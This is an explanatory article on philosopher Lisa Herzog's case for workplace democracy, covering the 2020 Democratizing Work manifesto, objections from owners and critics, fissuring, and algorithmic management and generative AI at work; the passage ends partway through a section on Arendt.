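# Lisa Herzog on workplace democracy and democratic control of technology

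## Lisa Herzog and the 2020 manifesto on democratizing work

Lisa Herzog is a German political philosopher at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. She writes about markets, organizations and the role of knowledge in democracies. She argues that workers should have a democratic say in how their employers operate, including the choice and use of new technology. In May 2020 she was one of eight women scholars behind an international manifesto, published in newspapers in 36 countries, that presented the part of this view about firms.

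Philosophers use the term workplace democracy for the idea that those who work in an organization should share in governing it, directly or through representatives. The abstract of Herzog's handbook chapter *Democratizing work* (2025) defines it more loosely, as the view that democratic principles belong in workplaces as well as in the political system. Neither definition settles how much power workers should have. A suggestion box gives them too little on any reading, while a worker cooperative, a firm that its workers own and govern, usually with one vote each, clearly gives them enough. Most of the debate is about arrangements between these two, some of which have existed in parts of Europe for decades. Codetermination is the general name for employees' legal rights to take part in company decisions. They may exercise these rights through seats on the company's board or through a works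 council, which a workplace's employees elect and which has legal rights to information, consultation or consent.

Algorithmic management, a newer term, is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers, which human managers used to do. A delivery app does all four when it hands out orders, times each trip, scores the couriers and suspends those with poor scores. Algorithmic management complicates workplace democracy because a right to take part in decisions gives workers less influence when a software supplier has already made many of them.

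### From economics to the philosophy of work

Herzog came to the subject through economics. In the Rhodes Project interview *Profile with Lisa Herzog*, she said she studied both economics and philosophy because she believed early on that anyone asking about social justice has to understand economic processes. Herzog's *CV and list of publications* (2023) lists an economics degree from Munich, a master's in philosophy and a 2011 doctorate in political theory from Oxford, and a 2016 Habilitation (the German qualification for a professorship) from Frankfurt. Her doctoral thesis was about the idea of the market in Adam Smith and Hegel. She then worked on a project on ethics in financial markets, for which she did fieldwork in a bank, which is unusual for a philosopher.

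Herzog taught at the Technical University of Munich from 2016 and moved in 2019 to Groningen, where, according to her CV, she started as an associate professor. She now holds the chair in political philosophy there and has been dean of the philosophy faculty since January 2023.

Judging by the publication list on her staff page, the University of Groningen's *Herzog, prof. dr. Lisa*, work became central to Herzog's writing around 2018. That year she published *Reclaiming the System*, an academic book about moral responsibility inside organizations. *Die Rettung der Arbeit* ("Saving Work"), a political appeal for general readers, followed in 2019 and won two prizes. Its table of contents already joins democracy and technology. One chapter title describes the digital world of work as a political task, not a force of nature, and another, about participation in that world, includes the question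 "Hierarchy or democracy?" Also in 2019 she published a survey of the philosophical debate on workplace democracy with Roberto Frega and Christian Neuhäuser, and in 2020 an article with Felix Gerlsbeck on what democratic firms might gain in knowledge. *Citizen Knowledge* (2023) turned to experts, markets and the knowledge that democracies need. In *The Democratic Marketplace* (2025) she extended her claim from the firm to the whole economy, judging inequality, economic growth and working hours by their effects on democracy.

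Her current research project, "Working Democracy", runs from 2023 to 2030 on a grant from the Dutch research council. According to the University of Groningen's project description, *Working Democracy. A philosophy of work for democratic societies*, most philosophers who write about changes in work ask whether those changes are just. Herzog asks how they affect democratic life, and how employers must organize work to uphold values such as equal respect. She combines philosophical analysis with interviews and other qualitative research on three groups: people who piece together short-term jobs, temporary migrants, and people in "digital work", where online platforms assign tasks and algorithms manage the workers. Platform workers can often choose when and where they work, which looks like autonomy, but they have no colleagues or workplace in the traditional sense. The description raises the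 question of what citizenship could mean for someone who spends almost a whole working life at home.

### What the manifesto asks for

The manifesto, "Work: Democratize, Decommodify, Remediate", came out on 16 May 2020, during the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2020) posted the English text that day, and ProMarket later reprinted the full version from a 2022 book.

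The manifesto starts with "essential workers" such as nurses, couriers and supermarket staff, who kept everyone else alive during the pandemic while companies classed them as "human resources". The manifesto calls them "labor investors" because they put their minds, bodies and health into a firm as shareholders put in money, and without them there would be no production. It also argues that employees working from home did their jobs without a supervisor present, which refutes the belief that workers need surveillance and external discipline. It concludes that workers are the firm's core constituency and should share the right to govern it, which capital investors have monopolized. Women's contribution in the two world wars helped to win them the vote, and the manifesto calls for workers' contribution in the pandemic to win them a say in governing firms.

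A few weeks of home working in an emergency is weak evidence about supervision in general, and being indispensable does not obviously entitle anyone to govern, since suppliers and customers are indispensable too. The economist David Kristjanson-Gural, a sympathetic critic, argues similarly in *Creating Integrated Collaboratives to Democratize Work* that if people deserve a say because decisions affect them, then the firm's neighbours and other outsiders do too. The manifesto's best reply is its appeal to workers' "investment". Unlike a supplier, a worker stakes health and life on the firm and is under its orders all day.

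Its demands inside firms are fairly specific:

- Works councils, which in the manifesto's view have at best a weak voice, should receive "similar rights to those exercised by boards".
- To achieve this, the law could require top management to win a majority in each of two chambers, one for workers and one for shareholders. Political theorists call this design a bicameral firm.
- Workers should hold a collective right to "validate or veto" the choice of chief executive, the firm's major strategies and the distribution of profits.
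- Governments should make their aid to companies conditional on strict environmental standards and on democratic internal government.

The manifesto describes German, Dutch and Scandinavian codetermination as a crucial step that stops short of real citizenship in the firm. A veto over who runs the company would go well beyond a minority of board seats. But the proposal is loosely worded. Firms "could" have to obtain the two majorities, and the text includes no rule for electing the workers' chamber, no size below which small firms would be exempt and no procedure for a deadlock. An op-ed hardly has room for these details, but employers would fight over them.

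"Decommodify" covers two proposals. Some sectors, health above all, should be kept out of the market, and the state should guarantee a job to everyone who wants one. Local communities would decide which work is useful, and the European Central Bank might pay for it. Kristjanson-Gural objects to the label. He argues that labour, in Marx's sense, stops being a commodity only when nobody buys or sells it, as in a cooperative whose workers are members. Unions, works councils and job guarantees change the terms on which labour is sold but don't end its sale. He grants that Ferreras, one of the three authors, has that longer-term aim, since she describes the two-chamber firm as a bridge towards workers buying out the shareholders.

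The third demand, environmental remediation, relies on a 2011 Cambridge engineering study which found that achievable design changes could cut global energy use by 73 percent. The manifesto argues that firms that answer only to shareholders will not make such changes, because they take a lot of labour and often cost more in the short term. It also claims that democratically governed firms would lead the transition best, but its only example is "certain socially minded or cooperatively run businesses". It does not consider that workers at a coal mine or a car plant might well use a veto to keep their workplace open.

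The manifesto does not mention automation, algorithms or artificial intelligence. Its remark about surveillance is aimed at distrustful bosses, and its design changes concern energy. One could stretch the veto over "major strategies" to cover a plan to automate a whole plant. It would be harder to include the purchase of scheduling software, which a company can introduce without changing its strategy and which may alter an employee's day far more than a new chief executive does. A works council with the powers of a board might review such a purchase, but the manifesto does not discuss this. Herzog's views on democratic control of technology are in her own books and articles.

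### Who wrote it and who signed it

The sociologists Isabelle Ferreras of Louvain and Dominique Méda of Paris Dauphine wrote the manifesto with Julie Battilana, who studies organizations at Harvard. According to the website of Democratizing Work, the initiative that grew out of the text, *Le Monde* accepted the piece but could not run it for fifteen days. The three used the wait to show it to five more women whose research touched on its proposals: Julia Cagé, Hélène Landemore, Sara Lafuente Hernandez, Pavlina Tcherneva and Herzog. These eight became the core group. They wrote to their close contacts, starting with women in academia, and the circle grew to include Elizabeth Anderson, whose work on employers as "private government" has shaped the debate, and later Thomas Piketty and Dani Rodrik.

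Besides signing the manifesto, Herzog saw the text before it circulated. She also belonged to the group that used its networks to collect the other signatures, as the Harvard Gazette's *Democratizing work for the people and the planet* reported that month. Neither account credits her with any of the wording, so the manifesto is poor evidence of how she would argue for its proposals, though it is good evidence of what she was willing to endorse and promote.

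Reports of the number of signatures range from 3,000 to 6,000, mostly because they were made at different dates. The note above ProMarket's reprint gives more than 3,000 academics at over 650 institutions in the fifteen days before publication. Democratizing Work also gives more than 3,000, from over 700 universities. The Harvard Gazette reported more than 5,000 within days of publication. The highest figure, more than 6,000 researchers at over 750 universities, comes from a page by Harvard Law School's Center for Labor and a Just Economy, CLJE's *Democratizing Work*, which mentions a book from March 2024. That page counts everyone the initiative "has mobilized", which may include people who came to later events but never signed the op-ed. The accounts differ slightly on the total for 16 May itself, so "more than 3,000" is the safe figure for that day because it is consistent with all of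 them.

### Equal dignity and equal voice

*Democratize Work* (Ferreras, Battilana and Méda, 2022) collects short essays by the three authors and ten other women, among them the rest of the original core group. Herzog's own contribution in print is a chapter of about six pages. The publisher's contents list gives its title as "Equal Dignity for All Citizens Means Equal Voice at Work", with a subtitle on epistemic justice.

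Epistemic injustice is a wrong that people suffer as knowers, for example when others discount their word because of their status. Suppose a hospital cleaner reports that staff are reusing masks, and the manager ignores the report because it comes from a cleaner. This wrongs the cleaner, whether or not any patients are harmed. In Kristjanson-Gural's summary, Herzog's chapter ties this to dignity: an employer who respects workers' dignity lets them say what they think without fear of dismissal. The chapter's title supplies the rest of the inference. If citizens have equal dignity, and dignity includes being able to speak and be taken seriously, then citizens cannot lose that standing at work.

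Herzog had already expressed this idea four years before the manifesto. The abstract of *Basic Income and the Ideal of Epistemic Equality* (Herzog, 2016) defines epistemic equality as everyone's equal right to speak up and be heard when they have relevant knowledge, questions or complaints. The article explored whether this ideal, applied to organizations, gives some support to an unconditional basic income. It might, since people who could survive losing their job can more safely contradict their boss. Kristjanson-Gural makes the same connection for the manifesto's job guarantee, which would let workers speak without risking their livelihood.

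This argument most directly establishes a right to be heard, which is less than the manifesto wants. A hierarchical firm could protect its critics, listen to them carefully and still leave every decision with the shareholders' appointees. Kristjanson-Gural reports that Landemore, in her chapter of the same book, claims both a voice and a vote for workers. Getting from a voice to a vote requires a further premise, perhaps that managers who can overrule their staff at will soon stop listening to them. That is plausible, but as a claim about how firms behave, it needs evidence.

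### The initiative since 2020

The op-ed turned into a lasting network. A French book, *Le Manifeste Travail*, followed in October 2020, and Herzog promoted the ideas in Germany that autumn. Democratizing Work's media list for the book includes her appearances on Bavarian radio, on a podcast and at a Berlin event with Ferreras and Neera Chandhoke. Portuguese, English, Italian and Dutch versions followed, then a German one in April 2025. The third demand in the title had changed from "Remediate" to "Decarbonize" by the 2022 English edition. The text had also changed slightly. The 2020 version mentions the "men and women" who serve those in quarantine, and the later one adds "especially members of racialized communities, migrants, and informal economy workers".

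In October 2021 the network held an online Global Forum, with Herzog among the organizers. It drew 3,043 people from 85 countries to 129 panels in nine languages, and sixteen national chapters formed around it. A series of online workshops began in the autumn of 2022. This activity shows that the idea found an academic audience, but the initiative's own accounts contain little about whether any firm changed its rules as a result. The nearest thing to a political result in the fifth-anniversary message from Democratizing Work (2025) is an expert committee on democracy at work that Spain's labour ministry had set up. Democratizing Work describes the committee as a hopeful development but does not claim to have caused it.

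In the same message, Herzog, as a member of the core group, asked supporters to sign a new call to action, "Social Economy: A Path to Climate and Social Justice". The call came from ASETT, a think tank in Spain, home of the Mondragon cooperative, and aims to expand the social economy, meaning cooperatives and other enterprises that put people and social purposes ahead of returns to investors. According to the message, such enterprises already practise all three of the manifesto's principles. This approach is gentler than the one taken in 2020. The manifesto called for workers to have a veto in companies that shareholders control, whereas a campaign for the social economy can promote a different kind of company without changing the shareholders' position in existing ones.

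## Arguments for and against giving workers a share in running firms

Herzog's argument from dignity justifies giving workers a right to be heard, but not a vote. Her other writings discuss further reasons that might justify a vote: the similarity between firms and states, the effect of work on people as citizens, workers' knowledge, and the respect that equals owe each other.

### The parallel with the state

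The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the parallel-case argument its best-known form in 1985. Whatever justifies democracy in the state, he argued, also justifies it in the firm. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. People who live under binding orders that they cannot easily escape have a right to share control over whoever gives the orders.
2. Workers live under such orders, since managers set their tasks and hours and can dismiss them.
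3. So workers have a right to share control over managers.

Most critics attack the second premise. González-Ricoy (2014) lists the usual objections that firms, unlike states, are voluntary, exist for profit and are meritocratic. The most important is that firms are voluntary, since workers sign a contract and can resign, whereas nobody chooses a country of birth. The economist Tyler Cowen and the political theorist Robert Taylor go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Economic Democracy*, they hold that in a flexible labour market the chance to leave itself protects workers from bad bosses.

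In *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, a 2020 essay on the philosopher Cristina Lafont's theory of democracy, Herzog answers that people can leave a religious group but typically cannot easily give up a job, because they need the income. This is true of leaving work altogether, but the critics mean leaving one employer for another, which many people do. A better reply is that a worker who resigns usually ends up under another unelected boss. A right to leave also does not normally cancel a right to vote. Dutch citizens can move to Belgium with little formality, but that does not entitle the Netherlands to stop holding elections. Still, the case for giving workers a share in running firms is weaker for those who can leave more easily. A programmer with three job offers has much less to fear from a manager than a meat packer in a town with one plant.

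Roberto Frega, who wrote the 2019 survey with Herzog and Neuhäuser, thinks the analogy between firms and states is a poor way to defend workplace democracy. He argues that it is inherently inconclusive, rests on a category mistake and distracts from the practical question of what democratizing a workplace would involve. The dispute about exit shows why the analogy is inconclusive. One side points to orders and sanctions, the other to contracts and the ability to resign, and the analogy contains no rule for deciding which counts for more.

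This does little to weaken Herzog's position. Her handbook chapter *Democratizing work* includes the parallel case among the key arguments, but in the 2020 essay she wrote that it might be "going too far", at least without further argument, to demand that economic structures perfectly mirror political ones. The comparison may still help to identify problems. Cockburn and Preminger, who defend it, apply it to an employee-owned and partly democratic British firm and treat exclusion from the democratic group as a serious issue there.

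### Habits learned at work

The spillover thesis is the empirical claim that taking part in decisions at work makes people more active or capable citizens. The worry behind it is old. Some twentieth-century thinkers feared that workplace dictatorships bred habits which would ease the way for authoritarian movements, as Verfassungsblog (2025) recounts, while others feared that frustrated workers would turn to communism. Herzog's version, in the essay on Lafont, can be set out in four steps:

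1. Democracy needs citizens who can listen, argue, compromise and let others persuade them.
2. People develop these abilities through practice, and most adults spend more time at work than in any other organization.
3. In many jobs they practise only obedience, sometimes to an algorithm.
4. So a democratic society has reason to change how workplaces operate.

Herzog warns that if it doesn't, deliberative democracy risks becoming a "middle class project", open only to those whose jobs leave them the time, energy and skill to take part.

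The studies summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly support the thesis. Lorraine Ryan and Thomas Turner (2021), using data from several European countries, found that working in companies with more democratic structures increased political trust and participation. Uwe Jirjahn and Thi Xuan Thu Lee (2024) studied German employees and found that works councils increased political interest among men but not among women. In a 2025 review, Eva Selenko and colleagues found robust correlations between political participation and skilled work, autonomy and good relations at work. They also found some evidence that grievances such as job insecurity push people into politics, which is nearly the opposite mechanism. The encyclopedia gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters because a slight increase in political interest might not justify the expense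 of reorganizing every large firm in a country.

Self-selection is the main difficulty. Laura Hanson Schlachter and Kristinn Már Ársælsson (2024) argue from a qualitative study that politically engaged people choose to work for democratic companies. A survey comparing cooperative members with other employees at one point in time can't show whether the members became more engaged at work or were already engaged when they joined. To find out, researchers need to follow the same people before and after their workplace changes, or find firms that became democratic for reasons unrelated to their employees' politics. Works councils are probably a better test than cooperatives, since few people choose an employer for its works council. But then the result for women is hard to explain, because if practice at work makes people more engaged citizens, it should do the same for women, unless they get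 less of it.

Even a large effect would not quite establish Herzog's conclusion, because society could instead leave firms as they are, shorten working hours and let people practise democracy elsewhere. Herzog raises this option herself and replies that its supporters must explain how to cut hours for everyone, not just the privileged, and where the deliberation would then take place. She prefers to have both political control of the economy and workplace democracy. She says it is hard to reject a more modest claim, that economic structures must not undermine citizens' capacity to deliberate. That claim is convincing, but a country with conventionally managed firms and a 25-hour week might satisfy it.

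### Knowledge that hierarchies lose

Gerlsbeck and Herzog (2020), in *The epistemic potentials of workplace democracy*, argue that firms might be able to avoid a conflict between fairness and efficiency. Defenders of hierarchical firms often concede that democracy would be fairer but object that it would be inefficient. In response, the paper applies to companies epistemic democratic theory, which studies when democratic procedures produce decisions that are good as well as fair. In outline, the epistemic argument is that good decisions in a firm need knowledge scattered among its workers, and that democratic procedures use more of this knowledge than hierarchies do. If both premises are true, democratic firms will tend to make better decisions.

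A hierarchy can lose knowledge in several ways. Subordinates keep bad news from their managers because those managers decide on their promotion. Each layer of management shortens and tidies the reports it passes upward. A manager may discount a true report because of who made it, as with the hospital cleaner and the masks. Often nobody asks, because an executive who has never cleaned a ward does not know which questions a cleaner could answer. It is unclear how common these problems are. *Leveraging Knowledge Diversity in Hierarchically Differentiated Teams*, a study of how status affects work teams, describes some evidence that teams discount the knowledge of lower-status members but calls past research on diverse teams equivocal.

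In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically how voting can help a group reach the right answer. If eleven people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. With more such voters, the figure approaches 100. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 25 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers the figure further. So voting helps when the voters are better than chance, don't simply copy each other, and are looking for the same answer. Machine operators probably meet these conditions when choosing between two models, one of which jams more often, but probably not when voting on a currency hedge.

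Gerlsbeck and Herzog hold that the relevant company decisions are either searches for solutions that benefit workers, owners and society, or attempts to manage conflicts between these groups fairly. The epistemic argument for giving workers a say is strongest for the searches. In a conflict, such as a vote on a wage cut, people are not looking for the same answer. Workers can contribute knowledge of how a decision will affect them, but pooling knowledge cannot determine how much weight their interests should have against the owners'.

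Critics also object that meetings take time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Gerlsbeck and Herzog, replies that joint deliberation may make up for this by producing better decisions and smoother implementation, because people more readily carry out decisions they regard as legitimate. This need not apply only to highly skilled staff. Antoine Bonnemain (2025) found that deliberation among French refuse collectors could make their work more efficient. For urgent decisions, workers could elect managers and leave them in charge for a fixed term. That would make decisions faster but weaken the epistemic argument, since an elected manager who stops listening to workers loses their knowledge just as an appointed one does.

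Herzog does not object to deferring to experts in itself. Writing about citizens and climate policy, Herzog says that trusting a technical expert is not blind, because there are reasons for it. The hard part is recognizing who the experts are and knowing what to do when they disagree. Firms have the same problem, and a job title is weak evidence that someone knows what goes wrong on a night shift.

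A hierarchical firm could get many of the same benefits from anonymous reporting and staff surveys. The epistemic argument, like the one from dignity, therefore supports giving workers a vote only if unelected managers tend to stop listening to them.

### Equal respect

*The Democratic Marketplace* relies more on respect. In Herzog's summary of the book, economic democracy means bringing democratic principles, especially "the equal moral worth of all members of society", directly into the economic system. She criticizes hierarchy on the premise that citizens are moral equals every day, not only on election day. She argues that bosses often have far more power over employees than the work requires, and that employees who must submit to it do not receive the respect that equal citizens deserve. Herzog concludes that companies should give workers both representatives at the strategic level and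 a part in decisions about their daily work.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers support for the middle step. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* he suggests that workers can object to some kinds of bossing even when it neither harms them nor invades their rights. He conjectures that they can object because they have a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy.

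One can accept all this and still reject workplace democracy. Workplace republicanism, which the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh has defended, gives workers only as much voice as they need to escape domination, meaning subjection to another's arbitrary power. A nurse with a secure job and a fair appeals procedure may take orders all day without losing dignity. On this view, Herzog's premise about excess power is a reason to remove the excess, but it does not establish who should hold the power that remains.

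Herzog's best available answer is that somebody has to decide how much power the work requires, and if managers alone decide, they will probably overestimate how much they need. *Five Epistemic Arguments for Workplace Democracy Over Workplace Republicanism* adds that democratic workplaces better protect workers as knowers, for instance by recognizing what they know and developing their capacities. How persuasive one finds this depends on whether respect requires a share of authority or only protection from its abuse, a question that facts about firms cannot settle.

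### The owners' case

One argument for leaving control with owners is that they paid for the premises and machines and let other people use them on agreed terms. Another is that they carry the financial risk. Shareholders collect what remains after the firm has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders, so they are the first to lose money from a bad decision and have a strong reason to want good ones. If workers could outvote them, investors would demand a higher return or take their money elsewhere. A third argument is that a firm needs a single authority to set one goal and settle disputes quickly, because workers close to retirement and workers with young children want different things from it. Cowen, replying to Elizabeth Anderson in 2017, cited a study which found that German codetermination lowers shareholder value by about 26 percent by reducing productivity. He added that consumers, most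 of whom are workers themselves, bear much of the burden.

Finally, some workers would rather have higher pay and no meetings. A law that made every firm democratic would take away that choice.

Herzog's handbook chapter responds to the objections from consent and property, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies to the property argument. One is that shareholders do not own a modern corporation in the way a family owns its shop, since the corporation is a separate legal entity in which shareholders hold only certain rights. Another is that owning things does not by itself confer authority over people. The philosopher Christopher McMahon gives the example of lending a car to friends, which does not entitle the owner to direct everything they do in it. The example also partly supports the owners, because a lender can still insist on no smoking and a return by six,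 and friends who dislike the terms can travel another way. The property argument therefore depends on the consent argument, and is only as strong as workers' real chance of refusing the terms.

A journal editorial, *Work and Democracy in Conflict*, centres the dispute on a more basic question, whether the right to property ranks above or below freedom and equality. People who rank it above will find few of Herzog's arguments relevant. But those who value property for its good consequences have to ask whether a more democratic firm could produce them as well.

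The argument from risk is stronger than its critics usually allow, but it favours workers as well as shareholders. An investor can spread savings over hundreds of companies, while most workers have one job and may lose their home as well as their income if they lose it. However, the threat that investors will leave is real, and it is hardest to address in firms where workers have a say but outsiders still supply the capital, as the manifesto proposed.

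On efficiency, Cowen's figure looks high compared with newer German research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that research finds only limited differences between codetermined companies and others. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis (1993) argued that democratic firms might even have an advantage where monitoring work is costly and each person's contribution is hard to measure.

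The objection from workers' own choices loses its force if governments merely encourage democratic firms, for instance through tax incentives, as Daniel Jacob and Christian Neuhäuser have discussed. But encouragement may achieve little. John Stuart Mill expected workers to move into cooperatives voluntarily, and most haven't, partly because banks are reluctant to lend to firms with little collateral. In a 2024 survey experiment by Soumyajit Mazumder and Alan Yan, Americans strongly supported giving workers more say even after a prompt about possible losses in efficiency. But respondents gave up nothing by expressing support, and willingness to accept a lower wage in return for more say would be better evidence.

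The title of Herzog's 2022 chapter, "What, If Anything, Justifies Limiting Workers' Voice?", puts the burden of proof on those who want limits, but her handbook chapter aims to democratize workplaces "without losing functionality", using different tools in different contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of possible limits. Small family businesses might be exempt, because formal accountability would do more harm than good there. Minorities in a firm, such as part-timers, need legal protection from the majority, and general legislation must prevent democratic firms from harming outsiders, above all by damaging the environment.

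### Who would belong to the electorate

These arguments assume that a firm has a recognizable workforce. Fissuring, the breaking up of large organizations through subcontracting and franchising, makes that doubtful. A cleaner may work in the same hotel for years and follow its rules while a contractor pays her wages. If votes come with the employment contract, she can vote at the contractor, which may decide little about her working day, but not at the hotel.

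In *The democratic case against fissuring work*, Herzog (2025) asks what is wrong with fissuring from a democratic point of view. She finds the argument that it makes for bad jobs less successful than one about social cohesion, because fissured jobs vary a lot and many complaints about them concern bad working conditions in general. When a company employs its own cleaners instead of outsourcing the work, they and the office staff have more chance to get to know each other, fairer pay is easier to achieve, and both groups may share some experience of democracy at work. Herzog concludes that fissuring is undesirable even apart from its more obvious harms, such as unjustifiable safety risks.

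Democratic theory offers two conflicting principles for deciding who should have a vote in a firm. Giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would include customers and neighbours, while limiting it to people under the firm's authority would include mainly employees and leave the status of contractors unclear. In *Time, integration, and social membership in the firm*, the political theorist Chi Kwok (2026) proposes that time spent at the firm should count. Joseph Carens, a theorist of immigration, argues that people who live in a country for years become members of its society and gain a growing claim to citizenship. Kwok argues that employees similarly arrange their homes, skills and friendships around a firm, so excluding them from its major decisions harms them more the longer they stay. He begins with Mike Heil, who had worked at an Indiana caster factory for thirty years when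 production moved to China. Heil lost his job and died of a heart attack seven weeks later.

Kwok therefore favours a graduated franchise that gives priority to long-term employees. This would give newcomers and temporary staff the least influence, although they are often the easiest to mistreat. He allows that they may have other grounds for a vote. He also condemns firms that use outsourcing to stop people from becoming long-term employees. This adds to Herzog's criticism that fissuring weakens social ties, because fissuring also blocks one way workers could earn a claim to take part.

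### Reviews of *The Democratic Marketplace*

Reviewers disagree about whether Herzog's 2025 book goes too far. In *Resenha da obra "The Democratic Marketplace"*, published in the Brazilian journal *Revista de Filosofia Aurora*, Morales Bravo (2026) praises the book's diagnosis and its use of empirical studies. He credits Herzog with the idea of "refeudalization", the tendency of markets without democratic checks to recreate feudal hierarchies. But he thinks she gives the environment only marginal attention, and he is surprised that she neglects the socialist tradition in a book about democratizing the economy. He also thinks she leaves open how to use technical expertise without letting experts take over.

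Morales Bravo's most serious criticism is that Herzog does not explain how to get from present-day capitalism to the economy she wants, when the corporations she blames have strong reasons to block the change. He argues that she needs to address this because she means to contribute to actual politics, not just describe an ideal society. Her call for experiments is only a partial answer, since the firms that volunteer are unlikely to be the ones blocking the change.

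*Is Capitalism Bad for Democracy?* (2026), a review essay in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, defends democratic capitalism against Herzog. It argues that she overstates the system's harms and greatly understates its benefits, and that her proposals for democratizing the economy face serious problems. It also rejects the assumption behind all her arguments for workplace democracy, which is that extending democratic politics to more of life is a promising way to improve it.

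## Who should decide how automation and AI are used at work

Herzog's case for shared control over technology depends on the claim that people can decide how it changes work. In *Die Rettung der Arbeit* she rejects the common description of digital change as a process that obeys higher laws and that no government can regulate. She argues that if politics and civil society do nothing, the change will be shaped mainly by large internet companies and firms that hope to profit alongside them. She also notes that the people who call the change uncontrollable insist on keeping control themselves. When she suggested to people in politics and business that employees should have more control over work processes, because they can often judge better how to use new digital tools, they responded with irritation and icy silence.

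Herzog concludes that democracies need to control the economy both from outside, through laws, and from inside, through participation in firms, because laws alone have limited reach in a globalized economy. In the interview *Die Sozialität der Arbeit* (2019), she said that employees should help decide how their employer measures their performance and should be able to collectively refuse to have some things measured at all. In SocietyByte's *Digital and democratic* (2021), she told managers that a town hall meeting is not enough if its minutes are then filed away and ignored. She also sees digital communication as an opportunity, because it makes it easier to involve many people in a decision.

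None of this shows that workers should be among those who decide. According to Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, leaders and managers now determine whether a workplace uses AI, which products it uses and for what goals. A defender of managers can agree that digital change is not inevitable and add that managers are directing it well. Rejecting inevitability means that no one can use it as an excuse, but the claim that workers should share control has to rest on the general arguments for democratic firms.

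The sociologist Walther Müller-Jentsch found the book weak on this point. In his review, *Vergangenheit und Zukunft abhängiger Arbeit im Kontext kapitalistischer Dynamik und Entfaltung* (2019), he calls it rather lightweight and complains that conflicts of interest between employers and employees appear only in the penultimate chapter. He writes that Herzog offers a beautiful vision but leaves unclear who should win back what from whom, and against what resistance. He credits her, though, with making working conditions a subject for political theory. In *Erwerbsarbeit und Digitalisierung* (2020), the sociologist Lena Hipp praised the book as a model of how to bring research to a wide public. But Müller-Jentsch's complaint is fair, because the "we" who Herzog says must shape digital change includes people who want opposite things from it. Morales Bravo made much the same complaint about *The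 Democratic Marketplace* seven years after his review.

Others object that work isn't worth saving. Herzog replies by citing Isabelle Ferreras's study of supermarket cashiers, who wanted to keep their jobs even when they had financial alternatives. They disliked particular working conditions and their lack of a say. In *AI, automation and the lightening of work* (2024), the economist David Spencer criticizes the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who want AI to create good jobs, for preserving work rather than shortening it. This criticism applies less to Herzog, because she welcomes a four-day week. Cashiers with a real say might well vote to automate the tills in return for shorter hours.

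### How common algorithmic management is

The best figures on software that manages workers come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD counted fifteen uses of this software, from allocating shifts to tracking workers' location and sanctioning poor performance. The philosopher Orlando Lazar, who cites the survey in *Trust the System* on the Blog of the APA, reports that 90 percent of US firms and roughly three-quarters of European ones use such software.

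These shares overstate the change because, as Lazar points out, much of this automation is very partial, such as software that records when people arrive and leave. The more intrusive uses are less evenly spread across countries. About 55 percent of the US firms monitor the content and tone of employees' conversations. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces*, tools that evaluate workers are very common only in the United States.

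Managers told the OECD that the software often improves their decisions and job satisfaction. They also worried about unclear accountability, logic they could not easily follow and poor protection of workers' health. A survey of employers can't show how the workers managed by the software feel. A Swedish survey of warehouse workers, summarized by the think tank FEPS, found that those more exposed to algorithmic control reported less autonomy, less trust and a heavier workload. The software may have caused this, or warehouses with the harshest conditions may have been the first to buy it.

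In the OECD survey, 63 percent of firms say they consult workers about these tools. But TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade-union response, points out that the firms mainly consult managers.

### Villages and protocols

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a rule cannot by itself settle how people should apply it. A pupil who has learned to add two might write 1004 and 1008 after 1000, and sincerely believe they are continuing in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule with another rule, but the pupil might misread that one too. In practice, people learn to follow rules through training and shared custom.

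Herzog applies this idea to jobs in *Villages, protocols, and the AI-driven future of work* (2025). The abstract of her talk on the paper, in Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *5th Research Forum session 2024-2025* (2025), outlines the argument. Workplace rules need interpretation, and in many jobs workers have had to supply it. Generative AI can now pass interpretations on to new workers. More of this interpretation may therefore move into systems that advise, monitor and sanction workers, and employers will have less need to bring workers together in one organization. Herzog expects this to reinforce fissuring. Some people would work in "villages", whose members keep the right to interpret or even write their own rules, while others would become "puppets of rules-with-algorithms" in "protocolled jobs".

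A hotel might tell its cleaners to leave every room tidy. A new cleaner who does not know whether this includes moving a guest's papers would normally ask an experienced colleague. If an app answers her question and checks a photograph of the desk, the hotel no longer needs that colleague beside her and can more easily hire both of them through a contractor. The cleaner loses a teacher, and the staff lose the conversations in which they might have agreed that the rule was bad and asked the manager to change it.

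Wittgenstein's point also counts against the prediction. If no set of rules can remove the need for interpretation, protocols can reduce workers' discretion but not eliminate it. An app's answer is one more instruction, and the cleaner still has to decide whether it fits the room in front of her. Villages are also not always pleasant, since older colleagues may interpret the rules to suit themselves, and a newcomer they dislike might prefer software that treats everyone alike.

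The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI gives workers more control over their work or less. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) reports that employees have significant discretion over how they use generative AI. Lazar, however, quotes a picker in a British supermarket's distribution centre whose managers keep repeating "just trust the system", and an Amazon warehouse worker whose manager told him that the machine had fired him. OnLabor's *Watchful AI* argues that AI-assisted fissuring already speeds up work and weakens workers' bargaining power. These reports can all be true if workers use AI as a tool in some jobs and are supervised by it in others, as Herzog predicts.

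### Decisions made from past data

Herzog's earlier article *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) examines what people lose when software makes decisions they used to make together. She takes three ideas from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Plurality means that people meet as equals and as distinct individuals. Natality is their capacity to begin something new. Judgment is the ability to assess a particular case by considering how others would see it. Herzog thinks all three can come together at work, for instance when colleagues discuss what their work is for.

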